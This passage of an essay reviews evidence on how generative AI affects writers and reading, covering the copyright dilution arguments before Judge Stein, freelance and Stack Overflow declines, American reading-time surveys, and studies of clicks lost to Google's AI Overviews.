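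The largest test so far is a group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. They began with lawsuits by the Authors Guild and *The New York Times* in 2023 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*), and both sides have asked Stein to rule without a trial. Outside groups have filed 56 briefs, and at least 44 discuss dilution, the theory that AI-generated works harm the market for human writing (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Publishers' and writers' groups argue that a flood of AI books is costing them sales and visibility. Kang's own organisation, the Authors Alliance, calls this "ordinary competition" and says copyright has never protected anyone from it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, argues that the author of *Bridgerton* cannot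 stop readers from choosing somebody else's romance, whether or not AI helped to write it. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a law review article, describes dilution as a new and untested theory.

Other critics dispute the facts as well as the law. A writer for Lawfare, a website on law and security, argues that past floods of new work have not generally harmed the market for existing work, so judges should not presume that this one will. The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues might have answered that objection, but in October 2026 Stein barred the authors in the New York cases from citing it, according to PayAuthors' *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report* (2026). The authors did not oppose the order, so it contains no judgment on the research.

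Chakrabarty was an expert witness for those authors. OpenAI and Microsoft argued that the authors' lawyers had funded the study. The authors and the researchers denied this in sworn statements, and Stein did not rule on it. The sales figures came from a large publisher and are confidential. Outsiders cannot check the results without the figures, though none of this shows that the results are wrong.

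Microsoft said in a November filing that print sales of 125 of the authors' books had declined more slowly after the launch of ChatGPT and its own Copilot than before, according to Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026). But the books all date from before 2017, and a book's sales usually fall fastest in its early years and then level off, so the decline would probably have slowed anyway. For example, if a book sells 1,000 copies in one year, 600 in the next, 450 in the third and 400 in the fourth, the yearly drop shrinks from 400 to 150 to 50. Printed books by established authors are also probably among the last that AI novels would displace, so these figures have little bearing on self-published fiction.

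Both sides have finished their written arguments, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), and the court will schedule a hearing before it decides. Judge Stein could reject dilution as a matter of law even if AI books are cutting authors' earnings, because copyright does not protect against every kind of loss.

### Work and readers that go to chatbots

Outside books, writers can lose work even if nobody reads low-quality pages. A company can ask a chatbot for text it once would have hired a copywriter to write, and a programmer can ask a chatbot a question they once would have posted on a forum. These losses also reduce careful writing. Better search results would help a writer whose pages rank below spam, but they would not bring this work back.

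Freelance writers have lost work since ChatGPT's release. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found that freelancers in writing-related occupations on a large online platform got about 2% fewer jobs each month after the release and earned about 5% less. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found that within eight months, advertisements for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21% relative to those for manual work. Both studies cover only the first months after the release, when the models were much weaker than they are now.

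Some of the lost jobs were probably for writing search spam, and losing those made poor pages cheaper to produce. But Hui and colleagues found that a good record did not protect freelancers, and saw some signs that the best were hit harder. Galdin and Silbert found that a well-written proposal no longer helps able workers stand out on Freelancer.com. Generated proposals crowd out careful ones there, even though no client chooses to read them for their own sake.

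Question-and-answer sites offer the clearest case of replacement. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to the others. Experienced users cut back about as much as newcomers. The ratings of the remaining posts did not change significantly, which suggests that poor posts were not driving people away.

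Low-quality text also reached Stack Overflow. Its moderators banned generated answers within a week of ChatGPT's release because volunteers could not keep up with the many that looked right but were wrong. The ban may be one reason quality held up, but it could not bring back people who had stopped asking questions. Without a public question, nobody writes the careful answer that later readers would have found.

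Wikipedia's volunteers face competition from ChatGPT and the work of removing generated articles. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that resemble what ChatGPT would write on the same subject with articles that do not. Among new and popular articles, editing and viewing fell more for those that ChatGPT could imitate. This suggests that people used ChatGPT instead, since a flood of poor pages elsewhere on the web would have no obvious reason to affect those articles more. Editors have also had to remove generated articles from Wikipedia, and in August 2025 the English edition adopted a rule that lets administrators delete unreviewed machine-written articles without the usual week of discussion. Checking articles takes time that volunteers could spend writing, and Neil Clarke had the same problem when he had to sort suspicious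 stories at *Clarkesworld*. Nobody has measured how many hours Wikipedia's editors lose to these checks.

The economists Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman, in an abstract reproduced by The Living Library, list the common predictions for news publishers as fewer readers, fewer newsroom jobs and more news "slop". Their study found a moderate decline in visits from August 2024, but no evidence so far that language models were replacing editorial staff. Editorial jobs made up a growing share of publishers' new job advertisements, though the number of editorial jobs could still have fallen if publishers were cutting other posts faster. Large publishers did not put out more text, but added images, interactive features and advertising technology.

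Large publishers have the least reason to fill their pages with generated articles, and Russell and colleagues found that small American newspapers use AI text far more often. An AI-written weather report in a small newspaper may have replaced a reporter's work, or it may have given a reporter time to cover a court case that nobody would otherwise have covered. To tell which, researchers would have to count the articles that reporters at the same newspapers wrote before and after the newspapers started using AI text, and nobody has published such a count.

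## Whether people are reading less because of it

Americans read for pleasure much less than they did twenty years ago, but most of that decline came before text generators were widely available. On the web, people open fewer pages when a search engine answers their question itself, and a randomised experiment linked this drop to AI answers. There is far less evidence on whether poor pages put people off reading.

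### Reading for pleasure since 2003

The longest consistent record comes from the American Time Use Survey, in which interviewers ask people what they did over 24 hours. *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years* (Bone, Bu and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 236,270 people aged 15 and over from 2003 to 2023, leaving out 2020, when the pandemic interrupted the interviews. It counted anyone who had spent at least a minute reading for personal interest, including newspapers, magazines, e-books and audiobooks. The share who had read peaked at 28% in 2004 and had dropped to 16% by 2023, an average fall of about 3% a year.

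The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* carries the record on to 2025.

| Year | People who read on an average day | Minutes a day, averaged over everyone | Minutes a day among those who read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 28% | 23 | 83 (in 2003) |
| 2023 | 16% | 16 | 97 |
| 2025 | 16.1% | 16 | 100 |

Americans aged 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes a day and watch television for 2.6 hours, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). People aged 65 and over read for 32 minutes a day, and those under 35 for about 10.

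People who still read spend longer at it. In UCL's *Proportion of Americans reading for pleasure fell by 40% over 20 years* (2025), Bone suggests that the public may be dividing into some who read more and many who have stopped. But the average could have risen without anybody reading more. Out of every 100 people, 28 used to read for an average of 83 minutes a day, a total of 2,324 minutes, and 16 now read for an average of 97, a total of 1,552. The difference is 772 minutes, or about 64 for each of the 12 people who dropped out. If those 12 had each been reading for about an hour, their departure would explain the whole rise. They may also still read on other days, since the survey covers a single day and will usually count somebody who reads every third day as a non-reader.

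Some of the fall comes from changes in the survey. It counted reading scripture until 2006, then moved it to another category. The share of people who agreed to take part also dropped from 58% to 36%. Results from other surveys differ on the size of the decline. In one government-backed series, the share of American adults who had read a book for pleasure in the past year fell from 61% in 1992 to 49% in 2022, but telephone polls by the Pew Research Center found it steady at about 75% from 2011 to 2021. Asking people about yesterday is probably more reliable than asking about a whole year, because they have less to remember and less room to exaggerate.

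### What an added effect would look like

Reading had been declining for at least 18 years when ChatGPT appeared, so generated text cannot have caused the decline. Earlier research cited by Bone and colleagues traces it back to the 1940s. Among Americans aged 17 and 18, the share who read a book or magazine every day fell from 60% in the late 1970s to 16% in 2016. Average reading time per person was about 15 or 16 minutes a day from 2017 to 2023 (ArtsJournal, 2024), so it had reached roughly its present level years before ChatGPT. Bone and colleagues mention digital media, money worries, shrinking leisure time and poor access to libraries as possible causes, but they cannot tell from their data which of these matter.

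Machine-generated text could still have made an existing decline worse. If so, the share of people who read should have fallen faster after 2022 than before. The share was 16% in 2023. At the old rate of decline, 3% a year, it would have been about 15% in 2025, and at twice that rate about 14%. It was actually 16.1%. With roughly 9,000 people interviewed each year, the margin of error is about one percentage point, so a doubling of the rate would probably have been visible. An increase from 3% to 4% a year would have lowered the 2025 figure by only 0.3 points, which is too little to detect.

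The yearly figures for each age group are too erratic to show whether reading has fallen more sharply among young people, as one might expect because they have taken up chatbots fastest. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *It's Read Across America Day!* (2026), people aged 55 to 64 read for 20 minutes a day in 2024 and 13 in 2025. A drop of a third in one year is unlikely to be due to anything that happened to books.

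The survey also misses most of the reading that this debate is about. Its examples of reading do not include articles on a phone or computer, and Bone and colleagues think it unlikely that the figures cover blogs or online news. Someone who gives up a printed newspaper and reads the same articles on its website could therefore be counted as no longer reading. The steady figures since 2022 are evidence about books and magazines, but they do not show whether people are reading less on the web.

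### Clicks when an AI answer appears

Whether people who search go on to open a page is a more direct measure for the web. Google now puts an AI Overview above many of its results. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. A polling company had recruited them by sampling postal addresses, to make the group as representative as possible. Together they visited Google's results pages 91,121 times.

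About 18% of the searches studied produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Only 1% of visits to pages with an overview led to a click on a source it cited. People stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

Overviews appear more often for long searches and for questions, and people might have abandoned those searches anyway. Chapekis and colleagues allowed for the wording of the search and for each person's habits, and a clear gap remained, although it narrowed as searches got longer. They also had to estimate which searches had shown an overview by repeating them on 10 and 11 April. Google may have changed some of those pages in the meantime, and such errors would tend to make the measured gap smaller.

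An experiment avoids both problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, paid 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks early in 2026. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them, chosen at random. For another 374, it deleted AI Overviews before the page appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of people in each group noticed no change or were unsure.

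Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who could see the overview clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people from whom it was hidden. The overview cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches that ended without a click to another website from 54% to 72%. The two groups behaved alike on searches where Google offered no overview, as expected if the overview caused the difference. In a later article for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the loss of clicks slightly higher, at 39.8%.

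Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. People did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more. Across the whole sample, clicks fell by only about 15%, from about 0.62 to 0.53 per search, because most searches still had no overview. The loss will grow if Google shows overviews more often, even if each one has the same effect.

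Ahrefs' *Google's AI Overviews Now Cost Websites 58% of Their Clicks* (2026) gives a larger figure. It compared click rates in December 2023 and December 2025 for 300,000 search terms, half of which now produce an overview. The 58% applies only to the page in first place, while pages in tenth place lost nearly 20%.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Fall in clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Searches with and without an overview, same people, March 2025 | 47% (from 15% of visits to 8%) |
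| Agarwal and Sen | Random groups who saw or did not see overviews, early 2026 | 38% for all results, about 48% for the first result |
| Ahrefs | Search terms with and without overviews, 2023 and 2025 | 58% for the first result |

In the experiment, clicks on the first result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per search on searches with an overview at the top. Ahrefs's estimate is close to this when comparable searches are considered. Its method is weaker, though, because the search terms that attracted overviews may have lost clicks for other reasons over the two years. Ahrefs also sells tools to businesses worried about losing clicks.

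The experiment covered only people who used Chrome on a desktop computer and were willing to be tracked for money, and the paper is still a preliminary draft. A third group, whom the extension sent to Google's chatbot-style AI Mode for every search, opened even fewer websites. But many of them removed the extension or found a way round it, so those who stayed probably liked chatbots.

Losses also differ between websites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compares English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages, and finds that overviews reduced visits to Wikipedia. It contrasts this with a rise in activity on Reddit, which overviews cite and link to especially often.

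### Households that took up ChatGPT

People can also ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used records of all online activity on the home computers of a large sample of American households from 2021 to 2024. By the end of 2024, 16.3% of the households had used ChatGPT.

Households that choose to use ChatGPT may differ from others in ways that also affect their browsing. Someone who has lost a job, for example, may use it to write application letters while spending more time on job sites. Blank and colleagues therefore used each household's browsing in 2021 to estimate how useful ChatGPT was likely to be for that household, and used that estimate to predict which households would start using it. They then compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 in households predicted to be more likely and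 less likely to start using it.

They estimate that taking up ChatGPT reduced search sites' share of a household's browsing time by 17.7 percentage points and news sites' share by 3.9 points, while games gained 9.9 points. Time on sites they classed as productive, such as education, shopping or job-hunting sites, did not change. Time on leisure sites increased by a factor of about 4.5. They conclude that people finish chores faster with ChatGPT and spend the saved time on leisure.

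The direction of these changes is more believable than their size. Households with a prediction one standard deviation higher were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT, and spent about 4% more time on leisure sites. The method attributes the entire 4% to those 2.5 households in every hundred, which magnifies it about forty times. Any unrelated difference between the groups would be magnified just as much. The margin of error on the 4.5 estimate runs from about 1.1 to 18. The figure for search is also too large to describe an average household, since Google and Bing together took up about 16% of all browsing time in 2021.

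The share of online time spent on news can fall even if people spend as many minutes reading it as before. If a household spends 10 of its 100 minutes online reading news and then adds 50 minutes of games, the share for news falls from 10% to 6.7%. The records also leave out phones, where a good deal of casual reading happens. So the study is decent evidence that chatbots replace some searching, but weak evidence that they reduce reading.

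### Poor pages or unneeded pages

A reader may skip a page because she expects it to be bad or because she already has her answer. The experiment mainly supports the second explanation. Both groups got the same kind of results from Google and differed only in whether an overview appeared above them, so the quality of the pages cannot account for the gap in clicks. Agarwal and Sen also found no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on the pages they opened or how often they left immediately. An overview would have prevented about 38% of the visits in the group without overviews. If those visits had been only half as long as the others, that group's average would have been about 19% lower than the other group's. People seem to have read the extra pages about as thoroughly as any others.

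The lost clicks came mostly from the first three results. In Law's sample of Google results, described earlier, about 18% of pages in those positions were at least half machine-generated. If the searches in the experiment were similar, about four in five of the lost clicks would have gone to pages written mostly by people. The fall in questions on Stack Overflow fits the same explanation.

Poor pages may still contribute to this. Someone who has opened several padded kettle reviews has good reason to stop at the summary next time. The experiment could not detect such a habit because it did not vary the quality of the results. A study could look for it by checking whether overviews reduce clicks more on searches where the results are full of spam. People who leave because pages are poor, unlike those who already have an answer, should also open a page, go back within seconds, and try another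 or give up. None of these studies followed that behaviour over several years.

People visit fewer pages, but they partly replace them with the overview, which is also text. In the experiment's closing survey, people who had gone without overviews reported finding information just as easily and being just as satisfied as those who had them. Nobody counted how many words either group read.

### Readers who suspect a machine

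Distrust could reduce reading even when a text is good. Dibia looked for signs of distrust in Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books, gathered in February and March 2026 from eight categories ranging from generative AI to gardening. The main sample was 863 reviews of one to three stars. A language model scored each one from 1 to 10 for how strongly the reviewer suspected that a machine had written the book, and Dibia then scored 50 of them without seeing the model's results. Dibia and the model agreed in 49 of the 50 on whether the reviewer voiced suspicion.

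Only 38 of the 863 reviews, or 4.4%, contained suspicion. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI, 5.7% for gardening and 0.8% for American history. Suspicious reviewers of gardening books often gave concrete evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist or pictures of the wrong plants. Seven of the 36 suspicious reviews that Dibia could classify gave no evidence.

Among critical reviews, 68.4% of those that suspected AI gave one star, compared with 50.1% of the others. The suspicious reviews also complained more about shallow content and poor presentation. But suspicion may follow from disappointment instead of causing it. Two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019, one saying the book "read like copied from ChatGPT", although neither book could contain any such text. Among reviewers who complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was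 about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% when it was on a non-technical subject. Reviewers seem to be starting to use "AI-generated" as a general insult for dull writing.

Suspicion of AI authorship did not visibly hurt the books. The 20 suspected books had a median place of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, compared with 7 for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. One averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 ratings, although half of its most prominent critical reviews said that AI had written it. However, Dibia looked only at bestsellers, so the sample would not include books that suspicion had kept off the lists. It would also miss readers who had stopped buying books from unknown authors, because people who don't buy books rarely review them.

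### Distrust and familiar sources

*Echoes of Doubt* tested how warnings about AI affect people's judgment of news. Researchers showed some of 897 Canadian adults short videos on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Those who watched the videos called more news stories false, but were no better at telling true stories from false ones. If web users react the same way, they will trust honest writers somewhat less, as well as spammers.

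In the experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, learning how convincing AI images can be lowered readers' trust, but they visited the newspaper's digital content more often. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* argues that fakes make every source look less reliable but increase an established newspaper's value relative to other sources.

That explanation implies that distrust moves readers towards names they know, but the researchers measured visits to only one newspaper, so they cannot tell what the extra reading time replaced. A subscriber may have read the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* instead of a stranger's blog, or instead of watching television. The readers in the experiment also already had a newspaper they used. Someone who has no such source and finds websites harder to trust may well read less.
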